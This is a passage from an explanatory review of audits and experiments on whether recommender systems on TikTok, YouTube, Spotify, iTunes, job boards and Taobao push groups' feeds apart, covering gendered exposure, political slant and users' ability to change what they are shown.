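Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, asked whether the response depends on the topic. They ran 68 accounts from American addresses, most of them in September 2025. Each simulated an interest in the flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change or US politics, and most took one side. Every account first searched for its topic and watched 25 videos that matched its view, then waited a day. For the next 15 days, it scrolled the "For You" feed for up to an hour a day.

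A language model classified each video from its description and a transcript of its audio. It identified the topic correctly in at least 95% of test videos and the stance in at least 90%. The accounts watched matching videos in full, liked them and bookmarked them. All but four accounts did the same with cooking videos, which served as a neutral comparison.

Thirty-two accounts started with cooking videos as well as their main topic. Matching videos soon made up about 70% of their feeds, but nearly all of these were about cooking. Another 25 videos on the main topic after the third day made almost no difference.

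A further 32 accounts, eight for each topic, started with the polarising topic alone. They still engaged with cooking whenever it appeared.

| Topic | Videos on that topic seen by eight accounts in 15 days |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

Cooking videos levelled off at roughly a quarter of the politics accounts' feeds and never overtook politics, but they eventually took over the other feeds. Pecher and colleagues conclude that TikTok suppresses topics associated with misinformation. They doubt that popularity explains the whole difference, because leading hashtags about vaccines and US politics were used a similar number of times, around 20 to 30 million.

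The script may have contributed to the disappearance of climate videos, though. An account could respond only to the videos it was shown, so when the feed offered many cooking videos and hardly any about climate change, the account sent many positive signals about cooking and almost none about the climate. It also skipped climate videos that took the opposite side, which a recommender could count as a lack of interest in the topic. A group of accounts that skipped cooking videos would show how much of the disappearance was due to TikTok and how much to the competing interest in cooking.

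Left-wing and right-wing accounts saw mostly videos from their own side, with occasional exceptions. Neither side received significantly more matching videos than the other. The balance within each feed showed no drift over the 15 days, so the feeds separated early and then stayed about equally far apart. Accounts that wanted to see the flat-earth theory debunked received an average of only eight videos about it, so most of the 735 went to accounts that supported the theory. Accounts with opposite views can therefore differ in how much they see about a subject, as well as in which side they see.

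The last four accounts engaged equally with both sides of US politics for nine days in January 2026, but the political videos they were shown leaned heavily left from the start. On a scale from −1 (all left) to 1 (all right), the balance moved from about −0.7 to −0.8. If the scale is the difference between the two shares, the share of left-leaning videos rose from about 85% to 90%. Pecher and colleagues note that current events may have increased the supply of such videos. Data from four accounts in one month aren't enough to distinguish that effect from a preference built into the ranking.

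### Viewing time without a history

Political content disappeared much faster on YouTube Shorts. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel, 2025) started from 4,542 videos about the South China Sea dispute, Taiwan's 2024 election and general subjects. A browser followed 50 recommendations in a row from each video. The researchers did this with three viewing times (3 seconds, 15 seconds and up to a minute) and collected 685,842 videos in total.

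For the two political subjects, relevance to the starting video fell almost to zero at the first recommendation, regardless of viewing time. Entertainment mostly replaced politics, and the recommended videos had far more views and likes than the starting ones. Cakmak and colleagues conclude that watching for longer does not stop recommendations from drifting away from politics.

Their design supports a narrower conclusion. Every session began in a new browser with no login, cookies or history, and the browser played every video in the chain for the same set time. Playing a politics video and a comedy video for 15 seconds each shows no preference between them. A test of small differences in viewing time would play one for 15 seconds and the other for 10, as with Tom and Nadia.

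The audit shows that YouTube starts by recommending popular entertainment to a viewer it knows almost nothing about. This fits the homogenisation view for new users. It doesn't conflict with the heavily political feeds on TikTok, because the accounts that got those feeds had searched for political videos and then liked every one that matched their views.

### Accounts coded as male and female on YouTube

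Audits have examined gender more closely than any other group difference. The largest of these audits on a video platform, *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used 160 accounts, half coded as male and half as female solely by what they watched. Male-coded accounts favoured cars, sport and gaming, and female-coded accounts favoured YouTube's "Howto & Style" and "People & Blogs" categories. These choices reflect published data on YouTube's audiences.

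Each account began with ten videos, eight from its group's categories and two from "News & Politics". It then took 150 steps through YouTube's recommendations, splitting its clicks in the same 80/20 ratio. The accounts received 509,336 recommendations, of which 78,728 were political.

Both groups chose politics equally often, but over the last 50 steps, political videos made up 17.2% of recommendations for female-coded accounts and 13.4% for male-coded ones. The amplification factor is undefined here because the behavioural gap in politics was zero. The gap in exposure must have come from the large difference in the other 80% of clicks. It seems to have stopped growing, since it was 4.0 percentage points over the last 70 steps and 3.7 over the last 30.

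The political videos also covered different issues. The last two columns of the table are approximate because they are each issue's average share of political videos multiplied by politics' average share of recommendations.

| Issue | Political videos, male-coded | Political videos, female-coded | All recommendations, male-coded | All recommendations, female-coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law and crime | 17.8% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
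| Defence | 24.5% | 17.3% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Macroeconomics | 4.6% | 6.0% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Space, science and technology | 3.0% | 4.7% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

International affairs and culture also made up a larger share of the political videos that female-coded accounts received. The law and crime result is the most secure, because its p-value of 0.000005 would remain significant after correcting for the roughly 20 issues Tan and colleagues compared, while the defence result's 0.04 would not. The defence gap also nearly disappears when measured as a share of all recommendations, because the female-coded accounts saw more politics overall.

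Male-coded and female-coded accounts received similar shares of right-leaning videos, at 11.5% and 12.5% of political recommendations. Male-coded accounts saw somewhat more left-leaning videos (22.9% compared with 18.0%) and fewer neutral ones.

Tan and colleagues also found that male-coded accounts were shown a slightly wider mix of YouTube categories. The script could have caused this on its own, because it sent male-coded accounts to three favourite categories and female-coded accounts to two.

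Such comparisons need many accounts because individual accounts vary widely. In this study, the standard deviation was 7.8 points in the male-coded group and 10.1 in the female-coded group. With 80 accounts in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 3.8-point gap runs from about 1.0 to 6.6 points. With three accounts in each, the standard error alone would be 7.4 points, too large to distinguish a gap of this size from chance variation. A study would need nearly 90 accounts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

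The accounts were designed to differ only in what they watched, so declared gender can't explain the results. The results may come from collaborative filtering, if people who watch cars and sport also tend to watch crime reports. Alternatively, YouTube may match videos by their content, or lifestyle channels may publish more videos about culture and foreign countries.

Tan and colleagues favour collaborative filtering as the explanation. They grouped accounts into communities that had seen many of the same political videos. The issues that other members of an account's community clicked on predicted the account's next recommendations as accurately as its own clicks did. But grouping accounts by shared videos puts accounts that see similar things together, so the grouping itself creates part of this relationship.

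They also simulated a recommender that treats two users as more similar if they have the same gender label. The simulated groups started with random political interests and gradually separated. But the model contains no link between labels and issues, so the opposite result would be just as likely. It can therefore explain why two groups would separate, but not why the male-coded group would be shown content about crime.

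### Small tests with teenage personas

Campaigners and public bodies have mostly asked whether boys see misogynistic videos. Their tests use far fewer accounts, and most include no girls.

The children's charity Plan International UK modelled TikTok accounts on 13- to 16-year-olds with interests such as football, gaming, dance and music. Researchers used the accounts for up to 20 minutes a day over five days. Plan International UK's notes on the method list six personas. The charity found the feeds "clearly gendered" within the first 20 minutes, according to Hits Radio's *Online feeds telling young people ‘how they should look and behave’*. Girls' accounts received videos promoting unrealistic beauty standards and luxury, while boys' accounts received videos glorifying wealth and physical strength, along with misogynistic narratives. One account, for a 13-year-old girl interested in music,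 dance and drama, later received videos about suicide and self-harm.

The last result shows that TikTok can recommend such material to an account with ordinary interests. One account is enough to show this, but six are too few to estimate a difference between boys and girls. If the boys' interests also differed from the girls', their feeds may have differed because of interests such as football and dance rather than gender. Giving a boy and a girl the same interest in football would separate the effect of gender from that of interests, provided researchers repeated the test with many such pairs.

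In a Danish study described in B.T.'s *Unge mænd møder kvindefjendsk indhold efter få minutters scrolling* (2026), the Center for Digital Pædagogik and the analysis firm Analyse & Tal created eight profiles of men aged 16 to 19 with interests in fitness, dating, investment and gaming. The profiles searched for and engaged with videos on those subjects, then scrolled automatically for an hour. The first video from the "manosphere", a loose network of communities hostile to women or to their freedom, appeared after three minutes on average and after 21 seconds in the fastest case.

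The same researchers analysed a year of viewing history from 29 real men aged 15 to 22, and identified five to six manosphere videos a week. They describe this as a minimum because they couldn't identify all such content, and the men were not a representative sample. Still, the rate seems much lower than for the scripted profiles. If each video in the automatic test played for ten seconds, a three-minute wait would mean a rate of roughly one in 18. If the real men watched 332 videos a day, as the TikTok users studied by Masood and colleagues did, their rate would be about one in 400. Both assumptions could be well off, but they would have to be very wrong to close that gap. In Movember's *Inside the manosphere*, which also used young men's actual viewing, 0.87% of videos showed explicit harm to oneself or others, including misogyny.

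Two earlier tests followed accounts for longer. *Recommending Toxicity*, a report from Dublin City University (DCU Anti-Bullying Centre, 2024), used ten blank phones, five for TikTok and five for YouTube Shorts. On each platform, two accounts for boys sought typical male interests such as sport and video games, two sought manosphere content, and one blank account served as a control. The report found that every male account received masculinist, anti-feminist or other extremist content, and that the amount rose rapidly once an account watched it. That increase is evidence of a feedback loop on the platforms, but the test had no accounts for girls, so it could not measure a gap between the sexes.

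For the University of Kent's *Social media algorithms amplify misogynistic content to teens*, researchers modelled TikTok accounts on interviews with young people who engaged with or produced radical material online. They used the accounts to look for videos about subjects such as loneliness or self-improvement. After five days, misogynistic videos were four times as common in TikTok's suggestions as at the start. Because the accounts were based on these interviews, they represent boys already vulnerable to such content, not boys in general.

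Most of these tests also look for only one kind of hostility. If girls' feeds contained more hostility towards men, a search for misogyny would miss it. *From Personalization to Polarization* (Neske, 2025) instead counted hostility towards any gender in an audit of Instagram with 18 accounts.

### Which input produces a gendered gap

To learn whether a platform reacts to gender itself, researchers have to vary declared gender and keep everything else the same. *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems* (Zhang and Kuhn, 2025) did this on China's four largest job boards, using 2,240 fictitious job seekers in pairs. Both members of a pair had the same qualifications and wanted the same kind of job in the same city. They differed only in declared gender and a name to match that gender.

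The researchers recorded each profile's recommendations as soon as it went online, before it had viewed or applied for anything. Over the following weeks, each profile logged in three more times at two-week intervals and applied for the top ten jobs on its list. The researchers collected new recommendations before and after each set of applications. This schedule separates three possible causes of a gap:

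- the contents of the profile, which are available from the start;
- recruiters' reactions to the profile, which begin once it is public;
- the job seeker's own applications.

Paired male and female test accounts saw mostly the same jobs, with an overlap of 87.6%. Across all recommendations, the jobs shown to female accounts paid 0.2% less and required 0.9% less experience. They also contained slightly more stereotypically female language, such as "patient" and "careful", by 0.07 standard deviations. Among the roughly one-eighth of recommendations that only one account in a pair saw, the pay gap was 1.5% and the language gap was 0.58 standard deviations.

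Most of the gaps were already present at the first login, when the profiles had no behaviour for the system to learn from. The boards must therefore have used declared gender, or possibly the name, as a direct input. Chinese law permits this. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems* (Zhang and Kuhn, 2024), concluded that item-based collaborative filtering and recruiters' reactions contributed little to the gaps.

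The newer version qualifies this slightly. As the profiles followed the boards' advice, the share of jobs that only one member of a pair saw rose from 9.7% to 17.6%. Some of that rise could be due to chance, since two profiles that apply for different jobs will be shown increasingly different jobs whatever their gender. But the gap in stereotypically female language also grew, from just over 0.04 to more than 0.10 standard deviations. Gaps in pay, education, experience, firm size and stereotypically male language showed no clear trend. When Zhang and Kuhn compared lists from immediately before and after each set of applications, which left recruiters no time to react, none of the six gaps grew significantly. The test had limited power, so the profiles' own applications may still have had a small effect.

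The finding about collaborative filtering is also limited to what the boards learned from each new profile's own applications. Zhang and Kuhn classify a method as content-based if it matches a woman's profile to similar profiles and then recommends jobs that those people applied for. They also classify systems that learned from earlier users' behaviour how to match profiles to jobs as content-based. Other people's choices could therefore have shaped the gap at the first login, with declared gender determining whose choices the system used.

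In the two-group model, using gender as a label would amount to a high $w$ from the start, because the label identifies a user's group before the user has done anything. If a platform uses gender this way, a small difference between men and women could persist or grow even when their recent clicks are nearly the same.

The job-board audit shows that a difference in declared gender can produce a gendered gap without a difference in behaviour, but it is less clear whether this happens on video platforms. A job board has little information about a new user except the profile, while a video feed can record hundreds of reactions within a few hours. The YouTube audit by Tan and colleagues shows that behaviour can produce a gendered gap even when declared gender is the same. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* mentions an earlier test of demographic factors by Kaplan and Sapiezynski, who found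 that age had the most influence on content and advertising.

An audit that varied both declared gender and behaviour would need four kinds of account: male and female accounts following a sport script, and male and female accounts following a lifestyle script. It could then measure the effect of declared gender by comparing accounts with the same script, and the effect of behaviour by comparing accounts with the same declared gender. Pecher and colleagues already have part of such a dataset, since half of their accounts were male and half female, but they report their results by topic and stance.

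### From a script to a population

The male-coded accounts on YouTube made 80% of their clicks on cars, sport and gaming, and the female-coded accounts made none of theirs there. The clicks of real men and women overlap much more. If men made 50% of their clicks in these categories and women made 40%, and recommendations changed in proportion to the difference in clicks, the 3.8-point gap in political content would shrink to about 0.5 points. Detecting a gap that small would take more than 5,000 test accounts in each group.

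But the response may not be proportional, as the threshold in the simulation by Tsintzou and colleagues illustrates. The effect of a 4-point difference could therefore be larger or smaller than one-twentieth of the effect of an 80-point difference. Researchers could measure the response by giving different groups of accounts splits of 52/48, 60/40 and 80/20 and comparing the exposure gaps. They would do better to measure sport's share of the feed than a side effect on politics, because the direct effect is probably larger and easier to detect.

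Some scripted accounts also behave more consistently than people do. A test account that likes every matching video gives the recommender a much clearer signal than someone who watches half of them and gets bored. Other accounts click on whatever appears, so their clicks don't reflect any preference, which is the source of the amplification paradox. Replaying real histories, as counterfactual bots do, makes the starting point more realistic, but the later choices are still scripted.

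Even a perfectly realistic test account shows only what one kind of behaviour leads to. A group's average exposure also depends on how many of its members behave that way. Suppose that young men who engage with every manosphere video get feeds that are 60% manosphere, and that everyone else's feeds contain 0.5%. The average for young men is then about 3.5% if 5% of them behave this way, but only about 0.6% if 0.1% do. An audit can estimate the 60%, but only records of real users can show what share of young men behave this way and whether that share differs between men and women.

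## What studies of real users show about divergence

Studies of real users disagree about whether recommendations drive people apart, partly because they compare recommendations with different alternatives.

### Listeners on Spotify and iTunes

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, analysed a two-week experiment on 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never streamed or followed a podcast on Spotify. Everyone saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. In the treatment group, a neural network chose the ten based on each user's music listening and demographic details. Control users saw the ten podcasts most popular among people of their gender, age band and country.

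The personalised lists raised podcast streams by 28.9%, from about 0.077 to 0.099 per user. The increase came from people who would not otherwise have streamed a podcast at all. To measure variety, Holtz and colleagues sorted podcasts into 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime, and calculated the Shannon entropy of each listener's streams,

$$-\sum_c s_c \ln s_c$$

where $s_c$ is the share of streams in category $c$. Entropy is zero if everything falls into one category. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, it was 11.5% lower with personalised lists, which is like going from 1.9 equally used categories to 1.7.

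That comparison isn't strictly causal, because the personalised lists also changed who became a podcast listener. When Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect for people who would have streamed a podcast with either list, they found a fall of about the same size. Some of the fall may have come from people streaming less each. Listeners rose by 36% but streams by only 29%, so the average listener streamed about 5% fewer podcasts, and fewer podcasts usually cover fewer categories.

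Listeners also became less alike. An index of how far each listener's mix of categories is from the average mix rose by 6%, from 0.710 to 0.753. (With 13 categories, the paper's published formula can't produce a value as high as 0.753, so the scores probably come from a slightly different one.) Narrower listening raises this kind of index even if nobody's favourite category changes. For example, if the average mix is half comedy and half true crime, a listener who plays both equally moves away from the average by dropping true crime.

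The index also can't show whether groups separated. Control users of the same gender, age band and country all saw the same ten podcasts, and these lists differed between groups. Replacing these shared lists with individual ones could make any two people less alike while narrowing the gap between men and women.

A music study found that recommendations made users' choices more alike instead of more different. In *Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?*, Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues (2014) studied a plug-in for Apple's iTunes that suggested six artists similar to the one playing. They compared 858 people who installed it in March 2007 with 858 similar people who installed it in May or later, and tracked the songs each group added to their libraries from January to April. The share of pairs who had added at least one artist in common rose from 24% to 46% among the plug-in users and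 stayed at about 20% in the comparison group.

Plug-in users also added 78% more songs, and people who add more songs are more likely to overlap by chance. For example, two people who each pick 10 artists at random from a catalogue of 1,000 have about a 10% chance of sharing at least one. If they pick 20 each, the chance is about 33%.

To separate this volume effect from a change in what people chose, Hosanagar and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from the later songs, each as large as the earlier total. The share of pairs with a common artist still rose, from 24% to 35%. Relative to the comparison group, the rise was 10 percentage points, compared with 23 without the sampling, so roughly 44% of the effect came from a more similar mix of artists and the rest from volume. On their other measures, the share due to the mix of artists was between 44% and 55%. The sampling equalised the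 group's total number of songs but not each person's, so some of the volume effect may remain.

Hosanagar and colleagues also checked whether groups of listeners were splitting apart even as average overlap rose. They sorted listeners into five clusters by their earlier tastes. Relative to the comparison group, people from different clusters moved closer together, even at equal volume, while people within the same cluster showed no significant change at equal volume. If recommendations were separating groups with different tastes, people from different clusters would have moved further apart.

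The evidence has weaknesses. People chose whether and when to install the plug-in. About half of those who installed it in March removed it before the study ended, and the main analysis leaves them out. When the researchers replaced these people with members of the comparison group, the effect at equal volume was no longer significant on their main distance measure, though it remained significant for the share of pairs with a common artist. The plug-in also relied about 90% on the content of the music and 10% on other users' behaviour, so the study mostly did not test collaborative filtering.

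The Spotify and iTunes results are compatible because the studies compared personalised recommendations with different alternatives. The iTunes comparison group had no plug-in, and installing it gave people who played the same artist the same six suggestions. Spotify's control users had a shared list of popular podcasts, which personalisation replaced. Personalised recommendations can therefore make people more alike than no recommendations would, but less alike than a popularity chart would. This fits a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, discussed by Holtz and colleagues, in which introducing a recommender reduced variety across all customers but left the variety of each customer's purchases unchanged or slightly higher.

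### Shoppers who follow recommendations

Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems*, compared two kinds of shopper on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. "Followers" clicked on something in at least 80% of the recommendation pages they viewed, and "ignorers" in at most 20%. The researchers represented each shopper by the average embedding of the items in a block of 100 consecutive clicks, grouped shoppers with similar interests into clusters, and compared each shopper's first and last blocks over three months.

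The clusters of shoppers loosened in both groups. If recommendations were dividing shoppers, the clusters should have become tighter and further apart. A score that compares the separation between clusters with the spread inside them fell by an average of 48.4 for followers and 51.0 for ignorers. Ge and colleagues take the smaller fall as a sign that recommendations reinforced the followers' interests.

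However, they used about 24 clusters for followers and 20 for ignorers, and the score falls less when there are more clusters. In their own figures, the score fell more for followers when both groups had the same number of clusters. With 20 clusters, for example, it fell by 52.2 for followers and 50.7 for ignorers.

Another of their measures supports the conclusion better. It compares which users shared a cluster at the start and at the end, on a scale where 0 is the result expected by chance and 1 means no change. Followers scored 0.099 and ignorers 0.077, so followers' interests were slightly more stable, although the clusters in both groups had reshuffled almost completely. There was no significant difference for purchases.

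The study reports very small p-values even for small effects. In one test, a measure of how strongly all shoppers' clicks cluster fell only from 0.7742 to 0.7713, with a p-value of about four in a billion. Ge and colleagues calculated such values from 50 overlapping samples of the same shoppers, so drawing more samples would shrink the p-values further without adding information about other shoppers. The shoppers also sorted themselves into followers and ignorers, and people with stable interests may find more recommendations worth clicking on.

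### Slanted recommendations and political views

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site resembling YouTube so they could control what people were offered (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*). They recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments, one about gun control and three about the minimum wage. In the first three experiments, participants saw an opening video and then chose each further video from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. "Balanced" lists had two recommendations from each political side, while "slanted" lists had three from the same side as the video just watched and one from the other.

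Liberals and conservatives both started with a video from their own side. Compared with balanced lists, slanted lists raised the liberal share of liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered that of conservatives' choices by 12, which widened the gap between the two groups by 18 points.

Slanted recommendation lists barely changed attitudes in experiments by Liu and colleagues, who scored policy views from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Nearly all the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The two exceptions came from one experiment on the minimum wage, in which slanted lists moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. The first three experiments were large enough to reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04.

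The results for moderates are the most relevant to small initial differences, because Liu and colleagues randomly assigned them a liberal or a conservative opening video. The effect of that one video depended on the recommendation rule. With slanted lists, moderates who started with the conservative video later chose a much smaller share of liberal videos than those who started with the liberal one, but with balanced lists the opening video made no detectable difference to later choices.

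But such a difference fades under this rule, because each list depends only on the last video. Suppose participants pick at random from slanted lists. Those who started with a liberal video have a 75% chance of picking a liberal one next, compared with 25% for the others, a gap of 50 percentage points. The gap falls to 25 points at the second choice, 12.5 at the third and about 6 at the fourth. A recommender that used each person's whole history could make the difference last longer.

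In the fourth experiment, participants could not choose videos and instead watched a fixed sequence that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on attitudes, but moderates moved modestly towards the side their videos favoured.

Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US election, also found little effect on attitudes. As Liu and colleagues summarise the Facebook results, like-minded sources supplied a large share of what people saw, and personalisation by the algorithm accounted for less than half of this. By contrast, an experiment that reranked people's feeds on X did find an effect on polarisation, according to Becker (2025), in *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?*

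Political attitudes are also only one kind of preference. Someone could come to enjoy videos about guns, and choose more of them, without changing their mind about gun laws. Unchanged political attitudes therefore don't rule out drift in what people like to watch.

### Changing the history of real accounts

In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) altered the viewing histories of people's own YouTube accounts. For two weeks, a browser extension played a news video in a background tab every ten minutes while the browser was open. Half the videos came from centrist outlets, a quarter from left-leaning outlets and a quarter from right-leaning outlets. The analysis covered 1,188 frequent YouTube users, of whom 430 received this treatment and 336 were controls. The rest saw banners encouraging them to watch news,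 but the banners had no detectable effect.

| Share of news, treated accounts | Week before | Two treatment weeks | Week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| In recommendations | 7.9% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| In what people watched | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |

During the treatment weeks, news made up only 7.7% of recommendations and 3.6% of viewing in the control group. The altered histories therefore changed the recommendations, and people watched more news as a result. In the week after the extension stopped, treated users still watched about 0.25 more news videos per active day than controls.

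The treatment also narrowed the gap between what liberals and conservatives were recommended. Yu and colleagues scored the slant of news and political videos, with negative values for the left and positive ones for the right. Before the treatment, recommendations averaged −0.13 for very liberal participants and 0.35 for very conservative ones, a gap of 0.48. In the final week, the averages were −0.02 and 0.24, a gap of 0.26, though fewer participants were active by then.

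Even before the treatment, very conservative participants chose videos with an average slant of 0.59, well to the right of what YouTube recommended to them. In the counterfactual bot experiments, heavy partisan viewers also chose more partisan videos than the recommender supplied.

Yu and colleagues also estimated the strength of each half of the feedback loop from day-to-day changes. When the news share of recommendations rose by one percentage point, the news share of viewing rose by 0.16 points the next day. When the news share of viewing rose by one point, the news share of recommendations rose by 0.02 points. Together, these estimates imply that an extra point of news in the recommendations, through its effect on viewing, raises the news share of recommendations by about 0.003 points (0.16 × 0.02) two days later.

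This product leaves out the part of any change that carries over from one day to the next on its own. Suppose that 90% of any change in recommendations, and 90% of any change in viewing, carries over each day. The loop would then sustain itself only if the product exceeded 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, which is about three times the estimate. By this calculation, a change in news viewing on YouTube fades instead of growing. The margin is uncertain because most people watch so little news that its daily share of their viewing is erratic, which could make the measured links look weaker than they are.

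The extra news had no detectable effect on polarisation, political participation or beliefs about current events. Yu and colleagues point out that two weeks may have been too short for such effects to appear.

### Which parts of the loop each study tests

The table divides the feedback loop into two links and adds preference drift as a third.

| Study | Behaviour to exposure | Exposure to behaviour | Exposure to preference |
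|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz and colleagues | No, Spotify fixed the lists in advance | Yes, with random assignment | Indirectly, through listening elsewhere in the app |
| Hosanagar and colleagues | Not separately | Yes, with matched groups | No |
| Ge and colleagues | Not separately | Only as a correlation | Only as a correlation, through clicks and purchases |
| Liu and colleagues | Only through a rule the researchers set | Yes, with random assignment | Yes, for political attitudes |
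| Yu and colleagues | Yes, with altered histories | Yes | Yes, for political attitudes and beliefs |

The Spotify experiment provides limited evidence about the third link. Outside the home screen, where both groups saw the same app, treated users streamed 10% more podcasts than controls, and those who streamed there had slightly less varied listening. These effects shrank quickly after the experiment ended, and some disappeared. Both groups had the same recommendations during that time, because Spotify first withdrew the row of podcasts and later gave everyone the personalised version. If two weeks of different lists changed anyone's tastes, the change was mostly short-lived.

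None of these studies covers the whole feedback loop. Yu and colleagues come nearest, because altered histories changed recommendations, recommendations changed viewing, and that viewing entered the history again. But the researchers made a large initial change themselves instead of starting with two groups whose own behaviour differed slightly. They also didn't test whether participants had come to like news more or watched it just because it was shown to them.

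The slow loop, in which a platform retrains on everyone's behaviour, is even harder to test. YouTube has more than a billion users, so 430 altered accounts could hardly change what its models learn from the population. In a larger experiment, if treated and control users shared one model, each group's clicks would influence the other group's recommendations, which would hide part of the effect. A platform could avoid this by randomly dividing its users into large populations and training a separate model on each.

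The other limitation is that short experiments can miss a gap that grows slowly. Suppose the loop widens a gap between two groups by 5% a month. A 4-point gap would grow to 4.2 points after one month and to about 23 points after three years. If individual users' shares had a standard deviation of 20 points, a one-month experiment would need more than 300,000 people from each group in both the treatment and the control condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that 0.2-point change. The total would be about 1.25 million people, more than took part in the Spotify experiment. Measuring each person's behaviour beforehand would reduce the number needed, but a few thousand would probably still be too few.

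Short experiments can also exaggerate lasting effects. In the iTunes study, the number of songs people added rose sharply around the day they installed the plug-in, perhaps partly because the tool was new. The main comparison ended in April, between one and two months after installation, so it can't show whether people's purchases would have stayed more similar to one another's.

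## Whether the divergence lasts and what reverses it

A gap between two groups' feeds can outlast the behaviour that first caused it, because traces of that behaviour remain in three places:

- **The model's record of each user**, which includes past clicks, viewing times and the embeddings learned from them.
- **The accounts each user follows**, which keep supplying posts even if the ranking ignores everything else the user has done.
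- **The users' own tastes**, if exposure has changed what people like.

A gap between two users' feeds can come from the model's record of their past behaviour, the accounts they follow, or their tastes, and researchers can tell these causes apart by changing one at a time. If the gap comes from the model's record, two accounts that are now used identically and follow the same people will still get different feeds, and the difference will fade as new behaviour accumulates. A gap caused by follows will also appear in a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts regardless of clicks. A gap in tastes will appear when everyone chooses from the same evenly mixed selection, even on a new account or another platform.

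For example, the share of sport in two groups' feeds might differ by 20 percentage points when the feeds are personalised and by 12 when they are chronological. The accounts people follow could then sustain a 12-point gap even without the model's record. Part of that gap may reflect different tastes, since people follow accounts partly because they like them.

The model's record is the easiest of the three to observe. YouTube's sidebar recommendations stopped reflecting an old partisan watch history within about 30 videos, although the homepage showed traces of it for longer. Deleting a history may not remove all of its influence, because the model's shared weights were already trained on it. *FunnelAudit* (2026) mentions an audit called RecAudit, which tests whether a sequential recommender retains a user's behavioural profile after the user withdraws the data.

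### Leaving a narrow feed by changing one's own ratings

Users can try to change the model's record themselves. *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (Noordeh, Levin and colleagues, 2020) simulated this with a matrix-factorisation model and the ratings of 1,000 MovieLens users. In each round, simulated users watched every film the model recommended and gave it the rating the model had predicted. The study described each film by its scores on 1,128 tags, such as "futuristic" or "humorous", and measured variety as the average distance between films. With 100 recommendations per round, variety fell about 7% over ten rounds, from 6.75 to 6.30.

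Noordeh and colleagues then searched for ratings that would restore one user's variety. They tried two kinds of numerical optimisation, as well as simple rules such as giving high ratings to random films or to the films furthest from the user's history. None of these increased variety significantly. They conclude that a single user cannot feasibly escape the loss of variety, but their failed search doesn't prove that no such ratings exist.

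The result may also reflect how varied each list is more than whether a user's recommendations can change. Matrix factorisation ranks every film by its match with one user embedding, so the films at the top tend to resemble one another. New ratings can shift that embedding, but the new films at the top will probably also be similar to each other. A user's list could change from war films to romances without raising the variety score.

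*Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019) formalizes a separate question, whether users can reach different content. An item is reachable for a user if some allowed change to that user's ratings would cause the system to recommend it. The user's recourse is the share of unseen items they can reach.

Some items can't rank first for any user. In the earlier table, the video embeddings were (0.37, 0.60) for bread, (0.60, 0.37) for knives, (0.60, −0.37) for football and (0.37, −0.60) for boxing. Suppose the catalogue gains a documentary at (0.50, 0). That point is a weighted average of the other four, so the documentary's score is always the same weighted average of their scores and can never be the highest. If the system shows only its top choice, no new user will see the documentary first, whatever they like. Dean and colleagues prove the general rule that the available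 items, meaning those that can rank first for some user, are the corners of the smallest convex shape containing all the item embeddings.

They tested models trained on ratings of 10,681 films. With 16 numbers per embedding, their method could confirm only about 60% of films as available to users who had seen fewer than 100. With 256 or more numbers, it could confirm about 99%. The films it could not confirm tended to have fewer and lower ratings.

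Larger models are also harder for users to control, because full control requires at least as many adjustable ratings as there are numbers in the embedding. The rated items must also differ enough from one another. Dean and colleagues found that when users could rate only five new films and could not change their history, smaller models gave them more recourse and longer histories tended to give them less. Rating five random films gave slightly more recourse than rating the top five recommendations. Someone like Nadia, whose feed contains only sport, has little control because her reactions to similar videos move her embedding in only a few directions.

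*Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability* (Curmei, Dean and Recht, 2021) extends the idea to systems that make some random choices. It measures how high a user could raise the probability of seeing an item. Suppose a system shows its top item 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random from 1,000 others. A user can raise a reachable item's probability to 90%, but an unreachable item appears only through the random picks, and its probability stays at 0.01% whatever the user does.

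Curmei and colleagues also prove that making items reachable need not reduce accuracy. Appending one carefully chosen number to each item embedding, and a zero to each user embedding, leaves all predictions unchanged but makes every item a corner. The proof assumes that users can give ratings of any size to a sufficiently varied set of items, which a five-star scale doesn't allow.

Tests on film ratings suggest that the most useful control depends on the algorithm. With a recommender based on similar items, rating the next ten or so recommendations strategically had little effect, because those films were similar to one another. Changing old ratings worked much better. For users of such a system, a tool for editing their history would be more useful than a "not interested" button on each new item.

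Both reachability studies give upper limits on what users can reach, because they assume a user knows exactly which ratings to change, which real users don't know. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) instead lets people type what they want. In one example, a user who asked for films with inclement weather was recommended *The Perfect Storm* and *The Day After Tomorrow*, despite having no history of watching similar films.

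### Switching X's algorithm on and off

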